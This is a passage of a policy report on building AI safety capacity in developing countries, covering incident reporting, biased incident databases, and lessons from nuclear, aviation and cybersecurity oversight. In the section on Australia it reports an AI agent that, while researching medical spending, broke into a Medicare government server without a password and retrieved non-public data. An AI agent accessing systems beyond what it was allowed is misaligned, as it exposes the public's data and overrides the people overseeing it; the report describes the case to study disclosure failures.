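Course organisers could get much better evidence by using a lottery to choose among suitable applicants when there are too few places, then asking everyone in the lottery a year later whether they had tested an AI system. Those admitted and those turned away would have been equally keen and able on average at the start, so a clear difference between them would probably be due to the course. With about 20 people in each group, only a large difference would be distinguishable from chance, so several courses would need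 to pool their results.

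## Incident reporting

No public account of the courses and joint tests described so far shows anyone teaching incident reporting, though a lecturer may have covered it without the organisers mentioning it. It should be the easiest of the three safety practices to teach. A programme could cover the basics in a day with a form, some invented cases and a list of telephone numbers.

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, list 27 barriers to reporting AI failures, including a lack of structured training and a lack of staff who can assess incidents. Agarwal works for India's telecommunications department and knows its rules first-hand. Agarwal and Nene adapted the list from studies of cybersecurity and medicine, so it gives good reason to expect these barriers but does not measure them.

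### How a report travels

Suppose a local company supplied the chatbot in the invented East African clinic and built it on a foreign developer's model. The chatbot tells a patient in Swahili to take a dangerous dose. Five things have to happen before a clinic in another country can learn from this.

1. The patient or a nurse notices that the answer is wrong and that the chatbot produced it.
2. The clinic sends the supplier a record of the conversation.
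3. A regulator or a computer emergency response team (a national team that handles cyberattacks) receives the report and has the legal power to investigate.
4. The developer checks whether the fault lies in its model, repairs it if so, and warns other customers.
5. Authorities abroad pass the warning to clinics that use the same model.

When the developer is foreign, the chain is most likely to break at the third or fourth step. The clinic's contract is with the local supplier, so the developer may have no obligation to the clinic and may treat its report as a routine support request. A regulator could demand records, ask whether hospitals elsewhere had seen the same fault, and threaten to ban the product. But a medicines agency may have no authority over chatbots, and the emergency response team may not consider the fault a cyberattack. If neither has a mandate, the report goes no further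 than the supplier. The supplier can still correct its own instructions and filters, which may protect this clinic's patients, but nobody warns other countries. With an open-weight model, even a helpful developer cannot fix copies that others have already downloaded.

Some AI failures may go unreported because the people affected don't know that software was involved. Tech Policy Press cites a real case, described by the UN's scientific panel, in which machine translation turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". A patient who received such a translation might blame the pharmacist. According to the same article, civil society groups often encounter harms like this long before formal reporting systems do. A scheme that accepted reports only from companies and public offices would exclude those groups.

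*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) sets out seven choices for a new scheme:

- its purpose
- who reports and who receives the reports
- which types of incident count
- whether harm must already have happened
- whether anyone enforces reporting
- whether reporters can stay anonymous
- what follows a report.

The paper draws on nine safety-critical industries to advise the United States, which has many regulators to choose from. A country without a suitable regulator has to settle the second choice before the others matter much. Anonymity is also awkward in a small clinic, because a nurse may fear for her job if she embarrasses her employer, but the supplier may need to ask her exactly what the patient typed.

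### The OECD's common form

Even willing governments would struggle to compare incident reports if each used a different form. The OECD published a common form in early 2025. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, began with 88 possible fields from four existing schemes, including an incident database and a portal for product recalls. They kept ten that appeared in at least three schemes and added 19 to fill gaps. Seven of the 29 fields are mandatory.

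| Mandatory field | What the clinic could enter |
|---|---|
| Title | Health chatbot recommends dangerous dose |
| Description | The patient's question, the answer and who noticed the error |
| How the AI system relates to the incident | Direct cause |
| Submitter | The nurse's role, employer and email address |
| Supporting material | The saved conversation |
| Severity | "Hazard" if the nurse caught the error in time, "incident" or "serious incident" if it hurt the patient |
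| Type of harm | Physical |

The severity scale deals well with near misses. The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm, so a nurse can report a dose even if nobody took it.

A valid report can omit details that other countries would need, including the country, the developer, and the system's name and version. Without them, a health ministry abroad could not tell whether its own clinics used the same product. A short mandatory section makes reporting easier, and a patient may not know which model is behind a chatbot. But Perset and colleagues allow authorities to make more fields mandatory, and a country that imports most of its AI would do well to require these details from deployers, who can look them up. It should also require the steps to reproduce the failure where the deployer knows them, because a distant developer can more easily dismiss a fault it cannot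 reproduce.

Contributors from Brazil, India, Mexico and Türkiye helped with the framework, so it is not purely a rich-country product, but there is no good evidence that any developing country has adopted it. The OECD's catalogue entry, *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*, describes it as active and non-binding. The field for participating countries is blank, though this may only mean that nobody filled it in. The OECD encourages national authorities to test the form, but it is unclear whether it has trained any of them to use it. Perset and colleagues do not say what an authority should do once it receives a report, so a course based on the framework alone would teach people to write reports but not to act on them.

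### What the public databases miss

Qiao and colleagues found stable official reporting in only about a quarter of the countries they assessed, so researchers rely heavily on public databases. Two of these, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, accept cases from anyone, and editors review each case before publishing it. Reporting is voluntary and unrewarded. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to find incidents in news stories. It selects outlets partly by their web traffic, which favours large outlets over small ones, such as a district newspaper in Odia. The OECD plans to let the public submit cases too.

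Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the first two databases as they stood in May 2024. AIAAIC held 905 incidents and linked 424 (46.9%) to the United States alone, 59 to the United Kingdom, 53 to China and 21 (2.3%) to India. Canada had the next most, with 18, so no country in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia had more than 18 linked to it alone. Relative to population, the United States had more than 80 times as many incidents as India.

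Part of this gap may be real, since Americans adopted many AI products early. Another part comes from how AIAAIC records countries. Its country field can mean either where an incident originated or where it had its main effects, so an incident in which an American chatbot harmed a Kenyan might count toward the American total. Missing reports probably explain much of the rest, but the databases can't show how much.

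The AI Incident Database held 657 incidents and had no country field. The eight news sites its reports cited most often were all American or British, led by the Guardian with 143 reports. Four named people had submitted 320 of the incidents, or about half. With so few contributors, five or six more people who read the news in Hindi, Portuguese, Indonesian or Swahili could noticeably change the coverage. A capacity-building programme could train and pay them for less than one short course abroad costs, although they would find only the cases that local journalists had covered.

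Researchers who have used these databases since then give similar warnings. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database draws almost exclusively on English-language media and includes only a very small fraction of the incidents reported in the press. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, found the same reliance on English in all three collections. It adds that they favour sudden, alarming events over slow harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) used 1,901 incidents to study what companies disclose to investors, and warns that large, English-speaking companies are overrepresented. None of the three papers estimates how many incidents are missing.

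*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains how the gap can become so large. An incident has to pass several filters in turn before it enters a database, and the biases at each filter multiply. With invented figures, suppose there are four filters: someone notices the harm, recognises AI as the cause, gets a journalist to write about it, and a volunteer then submits the story. If an incident in one country has an 80% chance of passing each filter, and an incident in another has a 40% chance, their chances of reaching the database are

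0.8⁴ ≈ 41% and 0.4⁴ ≈ 2.6%

A twofold disadvantage at each of four stages compounds into a sixteenfold one. The paper's example is a credit-scoring system in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No victim can afford a lawsuit, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone identifying the problem. Few or no entries for a country are therefore very weak evidence that AI has done little harm there.

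### Plans for national schemes

India has plans for recording AI incidents, but they are not evidence that anyone can file a report with a national AI incident database today. Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* describes draft guidelines for sectors such as telecommunications, power and energy, which include a central database of failures, unexpected results and harmful effects. *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the government's Principal Scientific Adviser proposed a national database of safety failures and security breaches. These plans rate as "mentioned".

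There is also at least one unofficial collection. *Key Findings*, the summary page of what appears to be one person's database of AI harms in India, describes its numbers as a minimum. It says that victims of sexual blackmail are often ashamed to report it, that elderly fraud victims expect no help, and that India lacks trusted reporting routes in local languages. Little evidence supports its guess that the true scale may be ten times larger, but these obstacles are plausible, and a better reporting form would not remove them.

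Work elsewhere could develop into reporting schemes. The Global South network has plans for an incident database on gender-related harms. Kenya's Communications Authority has a regulatory sandbox for new AI applications and could require participating companies to report failures, if it does not already. Other regulators in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia may keep unpublished records.

### A late warning in Australia

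The reporting chain described so far starts when someone notices a failure. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and nothing in the public record indicates that anyone in Australia noticed until the company wrote to them almost three months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

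| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
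| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | About 92 |

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. But the weakness was still there in September, and a criminal could have used it in the meantime.

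OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* judged both the timing and the method of disclosure "inadequate" and recommended that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. The government appears to have gone further and decided to make reporting mandatory. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reported the decision on 10 November, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported plans for "significant penalties".

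Australia is a rich country with an AI safety institute, a cybersecurity centre that works around the clock, and a parliament that obtained almost 100 pages of correspondence. If the warning took this long to reach its leaders, a poorer country might well wait longer or never receive one. It may have nobody to check the inbox, and a developer with few customers there has less to lose by staying silent. This is only an inference, because the Medicare case contains no evidence about any poorer country. Parts of it could also be wrong, since a small government has fewer offices where a message can be delayed, and OpenAI may now be quicker to warn everyone.

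Training also has limits. About 83 of the 92 days passed before OpenAI contacted Services Australia, so better-trained officials in Canberra would have shortened only the last nine. A law requiring developers to report incidents within days would address the longer delay. A small country would find it hard to enforce such a law against a foreign company on its own, so it might have to act with its neighbours or rely on the laws of the developer's home country.

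### Should cybersecurity teams take AI reports?

Assigning AI incidents to an existing computer emergency response team is the easiest way to ensure that someone receives the reports. These teams already have staff, procedures and contacts abroad, which a new AI agency would need years to acquire. ITU encourages countries to create such teams and to share information across borders. India's team, CERT-In, has a legal mandate to prevent and respond to cyberattacks and works with specialist teams for finance and the power sector, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. Indian telecoms companies must also report security incidents within six hours.

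The objection is that many AI failures are not security breaches. Of Agarwal and Nene's 22 examples of telecoms AI incidents, 12 involve neither a cyberattack nor a breach of personal data. They chose the examples to illustrate the gap, so 12 in 22 is not an estimate of how often such failures happen.

| Failure | Security or data breach? | Who could judge it best |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent enters a government server without permission | Yes | Emergency response team |
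| A chatbot reveals a customer's private details | Yes | Data protection authority |
| A spam filter blocks genuine messages | No | Telecoms regulator |
| A credit model penalises certain postcodes | No | Financial regulator |
| A health chatbot recommends a dangerous dose | No | Health regulator |

Indian law shows how a mandate can exclude the last three. CERT-In's rules define a cyber incident broadly enough to include threats to public safety, so a sympathetic official might accept the report about the dose. But the incidents organisations must report include probing of networks, compromised systems and unauthorised access. Agarwal and Nene conclude that a telecoms company would not have to report an AI model that consistently gave one group of customers slower service, or one whose performance gradually declined. India's data protection law would not cover these cases either, because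 it applies only to breaches of personal data.

The Medicare case makes the objection stronger. It involved unauthorised access to a server, which a cybersecurity team should be well suited to handle. But the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet found that Australia's incident processes, although well designed and tested for malicious attacks, were not designed to identify or respond to a novel incident of this kind. Cybersecurity staff confirmed the weakness in the server, but the rest of the government did not consider the wider implications early because of uncertainty about whether the incident was new. If this can happen with a break-in, a team trained in the same way is unlikely to recognise a pattern of wrong doses in Swahili.

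*AI Incident Reporting*, from CeRAI, the responsible AI centre at IIT Madras, proposes an independent ombudsman instead. The ombudsman would supervise a federated database, in which separate collections of records work together under common rules. This would suit reports of biased credit scores much better than a security agency would, and a nurse might be more willing to write to an ombudsman. But a government has to pass a law, find a budget and recruit specialists before the ombudsman can receive any reports.

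A country with few specialists could use its emergency response team to receive reports and leave the judgement to others. The team would accept AI reports from anyone, keep a copy, forward each one to the right regulator within a day and contact the developer. It would need written authority to do this, and each regulator would need a named person who has to reply, so that reports are not just collected.

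Training for this role would be short. Duty officers could fill in the OECD's form for 20 invented cases, decide where each should go and compare their answers with those of the regulators concerned. They could then send a clearly labelled test report to a foreign developer and record how long someone able to act took to reply. Agarwal and Nene similarly submitted an incident to each of the two public databases to learn how the process worked.

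## What happened when other risky technologies were transferred

Most AI training programmes for developing countries began in 2024 or later, so it is too early to know whether the skills they teach will last. Nuclear power, civil aviation and cybersecurity have longer records. Governments and international bodies have spread safety practice along with these technologies through conditions on supply, outside audits, access to foreign markets, a professional community whose members check one another's work, and repeated training.

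### Nuclear power

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divides a new nuclear power programme into three phases. A government studies whether it wants nuclear power, then prepares to order a plant, and finally builds it. Each phase ends with a milestone, and the IAEA lists 19 issues on which a country should be ready before it goes further. They include nuclear law, an independent regulator, trained staff, emergency planning, radioactive waste, finance and the electricity grid. World Nuclear News' *IAEA updates SMR guidance for newcomer countries* names the United Arab Emirates as a country that followed this approach. The country connected its first reactor to the grid in 2020.

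A government can ask the IAEA to review its progress. The IAEA's *Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR)*, which covers ten years of these reviews, describes the steps. The government first assesses itself and supplies evidence. A team of 8 to 11 experts reads the assessment, interviews the organisations involved and recommends changes. The government then writes an action plan, the IAEA plans its training and advice around the remaining gaps, and reviewers return 18 to 30 months after the main visit. A typical two-week AI course provides training but no assessment beforehand or follow-up review.

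When a government cites a law that gives its regulator certain duties, the reviewers look for signs that the regulator has recruited and trained people to carry them out. They do not accept the law itself as proof of competence. By the same standard, an AI mandate that mentions testing would not be proof of competence either.

The IAEA carried out 30 review missions in 21 countries between 2009 and April 2020. Reviewers consistently found that countries preparing to order a nuclear plant needed to do more work on staffing and training. In several countries, the plant project was moving ahead faster than the laws, the regulator and other safety arrangements. On five follow-up missions, reviewers found that some countries had done what was recommended, while others had left gaps, mostly because politicians had delayed decisions about the whole programme.

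The IAEA's reviews are voluntary, and the government decides whether to act on the recommendations, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on Saudi Arabia's nuclear infrastructure*. The vendor has more power. Unlike some AI models, a reactor can't be downloaded, so a buyer has to negotiate with one of a few vendor countries, and their agreement can include training for operators and help for the buyer's regulator. But the vendor also wants to finish the plant and get paid, which gives it a conflict of interest when it advises the regulator.

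#### Bangladesh's record

Bangladesh is building its first nuclear power plant, with two Russian-designed reactors, at Rooppur.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The IAEA reviews Bangladesh's preparations |
| 2016 | Reviewers return and recommend a stronger regulator |
| November 2017 | Builders pour the first concrete for unit 1 |
| November–December 2022 | Fifteen regulators from ten countries review the Bangladeshi regulator |
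| August 2025 | An IAEA team reviews unit 1 before fuel loading |
| October 2026 | Unit 1 receives approval for its first sustained chain reaction, then for power start-up |

The 2022 review came five years after construction began. IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Bangladesh* (2022) praises the regulator's use of expert committees and notes that the government approved its budgets in full. But Bangladesh still needed a comprehensive national safety policy, and the reviewers urged the government to protect the regulator's independence. They also recommended revising the main safety rules and planning how to employ enough trained staff, according to the IAEA's summary. Although Bangladesh had been working with the IAEA's staged approach since 2011, its safety institutions still lagged behind the plant's construction.

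The IAEA (2025) team that visited the plant found its staff knowledgeable and praised a simulator for training refuelling machine operators. The team asked for better fire safety, closer supervision of operations and better protection of equipment during commissioning. Training seems to have advanced further than day-to-day practice. The IAEA stresses that such a visit is "not a regulatory inspection", so it does not certify that the plant is safe.

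Before start-up, the Bangladeshi regulator inspected the plant for two weeks with Russia's nuclear regulator and VO Safety, a Russian technical organisation, according to the Daily New Nation. New inspectors can learn a great deal from working with experienced ones, but these came from the country that supplied the reactors. The joint inspection is therefore weak evidence that the Bangladeshi inspectors could reach an unwelcome conclusion on their own. The later approvals, reported by bdnews24.com in *Rooppur's first reactor gets criticality approval, raising hopes of December grid power* (2026) and *Rooppur's first unit cleared to begin power startup* (2026), do not resolve this doubt. It would have been much stronger evidence if the regulator had halted work over a fault the supplier considered minor.

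Bangladesh received training, outside reviews and the supplier's help over the same years, so its record cannot show which did most for safety.

#### The Bataan plant

The Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines cost over $2 billion and never operated. In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) use it as a warning for AI, an example of what happens when a country ignores local risks such as limited engineering capacity and environmental hazards.

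President Corazon Aquino's government shelved the Bataan nuclear plant in 1986, the year Ferdinand Marcos fell from power and a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. Opponents also objected to the earthquake risk and to alleged corruption in the contract. It is hard to say how much each of these counted, so an explanation based on only one of them is too simple. Because the plant never ran, it has no record of safe or unsafe operation. Bataan could even count as a success for caution, though a very expensive one, because the objections prevailed only after the builders had finished.

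The Bataan nuclear plant is more useful as evidence about institutions. The Philippines had owned the completed plant for more than 30 years when, in 2018, it received an IAEA review for phase 1, the stage at which a country is still deciding whether it wants nuclear power. Buying the plant had evidently not given the country the organisations it needed to run a nuclear programme.

### Civil aviation

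The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee the safety of flying. It launched the programme in 1999 after a rise in accidents. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* explains the method and gives results up to 2024. Auditors work through up to 790 standard questions on subjects such as aviation law, inspectors' training, licensing and accident investigation. If a government cannot produce enough evidence on a question, the auditors record a finding against it. The finding stays open until the government fixes the problem and ICAO verifies the evidence. The score is

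(satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions) × 100

so a country with 490 satisfactory answers to 700 applicable questions scores 70%. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, a public website, allows anyone to compare countries. The IAEA's reviewers, by contrast, warn against comparing countries by the number of recommendations they receive.

The world average rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024, across 159 countries. Some parts of oversight improved far more than others, as these average scores show.

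| Part of oversight | World | Eastern and Southern Africa | Western and Central Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 → 78.3 | 58.8 → 73.5 | 67.9 → 82.6 |
| Qualified staff | 48.5 → 63.2 | 31.3 → 59.8 | 34.5 → 61.0 |
| Continuing inspection | 58.6 → 63.1 | 33.7 → 46.4 | 34.5 → 48.5 |
| Resolving known safety problems | 55.1 → 57.1 | 24.0 → 37.6 | 28.5 → 35.7 |
| Accident investigation | 53.5 → 56.1 | 31.3 → 44.1 | 39.6 → 50.3 |

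The score for qualified staff covers minimum qualifications, initial and repeated training, and training records. It rose by almost 15 points worldwide, while the score for resolving known problems rose by only 2. In Western and Central Africa, the gains were about 27 points for qualified staff and 7 for resolving problems. Governments improved much more at preparing people to find faults than at getting those faults fixed. A ministry can set up a training scheme without opposition, whereas enforcement may mean grounding the national airline.

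The staff score measures whether a government has a proper system of qualifications and training, but an inspector with complete training records can still have poor judgement. Among repeat audits, ICAO counted 50 cases in which a country's score rose, by an average of about 21 points, and 39 in which it fell, by an average of about 15. Skills and procedures that satisfied one audit had often lapsed by the next.

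More recent results from Africa follow the same pattern. The African Airlines Association's presentation *ICAO Global Safety Goals and Abuja Targets in Action* (2026) gives an average of 62.2% for the continent but only 37.7% for resolving safety issues. Nigeria did much better, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*, which reports that its overall score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026, after the authorities analysed the causes of each weakness and carried out corrective plans that ICAO had checked. The new figure comes from a mission to validate those corrections, so a later full audit would be a harder test of whether the corrections last.

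Nigeria's method of testing, fixing problems and letting an outsider test again is close to what an AI programme could do. African aviation authorities also direct help at specific deficiencies, and BusinessDay's *Nigeria emerges as catalyst for African aviation reform* reports 36 such safety missions to 14 countries.

#### What follows a poor audit

ICAO can publish a poor score and, in the worst cases, declare a "significant safety concern", which three African states had in AFRAA's figures. It cannot ground an airline, and the commercial pressure comes from other governments. The US Federal Aviation Administration does its own checks of foreign regulators against ICAO standards, and if a regulator falls short, its country's airlines cannot add flights to the United States. The European Union bans airlines it considers unsafe, sometimes every airline from a country. When the United States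 downgraded India in January 2014, Indian airlines could not add flights there until it restored the rating in April 2015, which gave India a strong commercial reason to strengthen its inspectorate quickly.

This pressure makes the effect of training hard to measure. A government may train inspectors because auditors found too few of them, because its airline wants to fly to Paris, or because a donor offered a course. Comparing countries whose airlines fly to Europe or the United States with those whose airlines do not would help separate these influences, though the two groups also differ in wealth.

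Accident figures do not settle the question either. ICAO shows that there have been far fewer fatal accidents since 1999 than it would expect if the lowest accident rate of the previous 25 years had continued as traffic grew. It credits the audits, but also better technology and other safety measures. In Africa, the accident rate fell from 12.13 per million flights in 2024 to 7.86 in 2025, according to figures from the airline association IATA in BusinessDay's *Most African countries delay, withhold air accident reports*. Accidents are so few that a one-year change could be chance, and the 2025 rate was still about six times the world average of 1.32.

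Countries have an agreed international duty to investigate aviation accidents, and ICAO audits whether they comply. Yet accident investigation scores lowest of all the audit areas worldwide, and ICAO finds that many countries lack the laws, procedures, staff and money for it. AI incident reporting starts with much less support, so a reporting form and a day of training are unlikely to be enough.

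### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity resembles AI more closely than aviation or nuclear power does, because it also deals with software that people can copy and change quickly. Donors have relied mainly on training, exercises and advice. A government that protects its networks badly does not lose access to the internet the way an airline can lose access to an airport. National computer emergency response teams do have a strong professional community. To join their worldwide association, FIRST, a new team must convince existing members, who do the same job, to sponsor it.

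Researchers know little about the lasting effects of the cybersecurity training. *Cyber Capacity Building Impact Evaluation*, from the University of Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), attributes this to weak and inconsistently used evaluation methods, which prevent people from measuring impact or comparing projects. Sheriff (2025), in *A Tale of Two Conferences*, describes the overlap between experts in cybersecurity capacity building and experts in evaluation as "a very thin sliver". GCSCC's *Driving impact* reports that organisations in the field promised at a conference in Accra in November 2023 to measure results better.

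A cybersecurity training programme can deliver every planned course without anyone knowing whether the participants later prevented an attack. Two British aid programmes illustrate this problem. The UK government's *CSSF Cyber and Tech Security Programme Case Study*, which covers work with Commonwealth countries between 2018 and 2020, says that "lasting results outweigh small investment and short timescale", but it is quoting the official responsible for the programme. The UK government's *CSSF Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (23/24)* reports that a later programme in Africa, which included security awareness and skills training in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, achieved almost all its outputs. Independent monitoring and evaluation of that programme began only in 2023/24.

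Recipients have the same difficulty. In Malawi, public bodies have run workshops, cyber drills and awareness campaigns for police officers, judges, technical staff and others. Researchers found no government institution there that used an evaluation method designed for cybersecurity capacity building.

Oxford's national maturity reviews assess a country's cybersecurity capacity in several areas, including education, awareness and training. Across 80 countries, better scores in these areas went with more vigorous use of the internet, even after allowing for national wealth. But internet use doesn't measure security, and the causation may run the other way, since a country with many people online has more reason to train specialists. The result is encouraging about training in general but provides very little evidence on whether a particular course had any effect two years later.

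More training from more donors can also make things worse. A speaker at an international cybersecurity forum, summarised in Digital Watch's *Main Session*, said recipient countries often feel overwhelmed by uncoordinated projects. Another participant called for evaluation to continue after a project's budget ends, and a third recommended measuring skill through exercises and simulations. A simulated attack a year after a course would show whether a team could still respond without its trainers.

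Cybersecurity training shows that a field can run courses for years without learning which ones work, and AI capacity building is now in a similar position. This does not prove that the cybersecurity courses failed. Because international cybersecurity training involved so little enforcement, its record also cannot show how much more the same courses would have achieved if combined with audits or market penalties.

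### How far the comparison with AI holds

Each mechanism has a counterpart in AI, usually a weaker one.

| Mechanism | Example from another technology | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on supply | Training and regulatory help in a reactor deal | Terms in an export package, grant or public contract |
| Outside audit | ICAO's audits of governments | Country ratings based on public documents |
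| Market access | US and EU restrictions on foreign airlines | Rich-country rules for AI products sold there |
| Professional community | Regulators from ten countries reviewing Bangladesh's | Joint tests by the International Network |
| Repeated training | Recurrent training for aviation inspectors | Return invitations to Singapore's challenges |

Conditions on supply are much harder to impose on software than on a reactor, which takes years to build and needs fuel, parts and expert help from abroad. A developer can copy an open-weight model at almost no cost and run it without signing a contract with the supplier. The supplier then has no chance to ask whether the country has a regulator, and cannot take the model back. Stages are also hard to enforce at national level, because a clinic can launch a chatbot in an afternoon, whereas fifteen years passed between Bangladesh's first IAEA review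 and the start-up of its reactor.

No international body audits governments on AI safety the way ICAO audits them on aviation. UNESCO's readiness assessments and the World Internet Conference's country ratings have no way to keep a finding open until a government proves it has fixed the fault. An auditor would also need agreed standards, and in early 2026 the International Network's members had not yet agreed how to test a whole AI system. ICAO used its 2020 list of questions for about five years, while an AI supplier may replace a model several times in a single year.

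An auditor could partly overcome that last difficulty by asking whether a ministry tests each system before launch and in which languages, who can stop a launch, and what happened after the last serious failure. These questions aren't about particular models, so they would stay useful when the technology changed. ICAO's audits likewise examine the oversight system instead of inspecting every aircraft.

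Aviation and AI also differ in who is harmed when safety fails. An unsafe airline can kill foreign passengers or crash in another country, so rich governments have a direct interest in checking its regulator. If a health chatbot gives bad advice in Swahili, it mostly harms local patients, so foreign governments have little reason to restrict trade. Market access therefore mainly encourages testing of products for export, as one of Dias's interviewees suggested. Pressure to test local services will usually have to come from inside the country or from a donor.

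AI is easier to test safely than the other technologies. Although nobody can rehearse a full reactor accident, a clinic can ask a chatbot dangerous questions without hurting anyone.

#### Procurement and cloud contracts

The comparison looks less bleak when governments are the buyers. Even when a model is free, a ministry usually pays a company to adapt it, connect it to official records, host it and keep it running. The contract can include testing and reporting terms, which a course could teach officials to demand. These terms work like conditions on supply, except that the buyer sets them. A development bank or donor that pays for the system could insist on the same terms, much as a reactor agreement can include help for the regulator.

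Cloud contracts could also require safety testing. Large open-weight models need several graphics processors, which many organisations in developing countries rent from cloud companies. The cloud company knows who its customer is and can suspend the service. It could require customers that offer medical advice to the public to name a responsible person, keep test results and report serious incidents. Governments could write these requirements into cloud companies' licences, so that small developers and private clinics would have to test even without a public contract.

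Neither kind of contract reaches everyone, because a small model can run on a laptop and a private company may use its own hardware. Cloud companies also have little incentive to turn business away, since they earn more when customers use more computing. To check a medical chatbot properly, they would need access to private conversations. Both kinds of contract are still largely untested as safety controls for AI. But large public systems in health, education and welfare affect many people and are among the hardest to run without a contract.

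A ministry needs both training and contractual power. ICAO's scores suggest that teaching people to find faults does not by itself get the faults fixed, and a ministry with strict contract terms but no testers would have to rely on the supplier's claims. Small countries can share some of the work. In aviation, ICAO allows a government to delegate oversight tasks to a regional organisation or another country. But the government remains responsible, and ICAO warns that it still needs enough staff of its own to deal with that organisation and use its findings.

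## How training shapes the safety norms of developers and deployers

Much of the case for teaching safety practices depends on the habits people form in training, including their sense of when a job is finished. Trainees go on to build and buy AI systems, and a ministry's contract can require a test only if someone in the ministry thinks to ask for one. As trainees gain seniority, their habits become procurement rules and professional standards, which their governments then defend in international talks. If this argument is right, leaving testing out of a course has effects long after the course ends.

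### How strong is the chain from training to norms?

Programmers whose course ends with a working demonstration learn to stop once the system works, whereas a course that ends with a test report teaches them to continue until someone knows how often the system fails. Some evidence suggests that people keep using what they learned. Kedir Yassin Hussen taught his Chinese course's curriculum to colleagues in Gondar, and about two Condor Camp participants went on to run evaluations for the UK's institute. But no published study appears to compare, a year later, people whose AI courses included testing with people whose courses did not.

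Weather forecasting offers a better example of a lasting habit. At the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, Celeste Saulo, head of the World Meteorological Organization, explained that its members have exchanged data for more than 150 years and check their forecasts against what happened (United Nations, *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript of the session on safety). Common standards and daily practice seem to have made verification an ordinary part of a forecaster's job. Verification is easier for forecasters than for people who test chatbots, though, because forecasters can check their predictions against the next day's weather, while a clinic has to decide for itself what counts as a safe answer.

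The evidence that trained people go on to influence purchases is much weaker. A speaker from an organisation that had trained more than 400,000 Filipinos told the Dialogue that local governments often have AI-literate staff but no budget to employ them in that role, and that procurement systems have no place for them. Egypt's representative said training that leads nowhere is a credential rather than capacity, and that Egypt had therefore linked one of its training schemes to a platform for freelance work. Both remarks are anecdotes from the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026), the transcript of the capacity-building session. Both speakers had programmes to promote, and neither gave figures on what graduates did next. If they are right, even an excellent course in testing may produce skilled people who never influence a purchase.

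Trained people can also influence professional standards by joining the committees that write them. The International Electrotechnical Commission told the Dialogue that developing economies make up more than a third of the countries on the AI committee it runs with the International Organization for Standardization. The figure does not show whether their delegates changed any standards or where they learned their skills. Rules can also change how people work. One of Dias's interviewees described how European law had created work for testing companies in developing countries. A government that cannot wait for its trainees to gain seniority could write the rules first and then train people to meet them.

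Geneva also provided some evidence about national positions. CeRAI, the Indian research centre that has designed an incident reporting scheme, asked the Dialogue to make incident reporting a core part of global AI governance, a request that matched its expertise. The weather services are a counterexample. They test forecasts every day, but when Saulo's organisation surveyed them about AI, their main concern was equitable access, perhaps because they take testing for granted. Pakistan showed at the same session that governments can also want testers without having trained any.

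The whole chain is therefore plausible but largely unproven. The practical case for training doesn't depend on all of it, because patients benefit if a trained official delays an unsafe chatbot, even if the country's position at the UN never changes.

### What speakers in Geneva disagreed about

More than 1,500 written submissions preceded the Dialogue. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. These priorities conflict only if capacity building leaves safety out. Over the two days, participants repeatedly discussed whether capacity building should include testing and who should do it.

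#### Build access first

South Africa's deputy communications minister put digital infrastructure ahead of skills, data and computing. Algeria's minister argued that a country without connectivity, computing and skills would have to govern a technology it could not shape. Conditions in some countries make this view understandable. Lesotho's deputy minister said that networks cover the whole country but only half the population has internet access, and that some people walk long distances to charge a phone. Only 51.5% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had electricity in 2022, according to an early 2025 essay from Brookings, an American research institute.

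A graduate who learns to test AI but returns to an office with no AI systems will soon lose the skill. If a diagnostic tool would help a district with no doctor, waiting two years for a national testing team could cause more deaths than the tool's errors would. A finance minister with a small budget can reasonably decide to fund electricity for clinics before AI testing.

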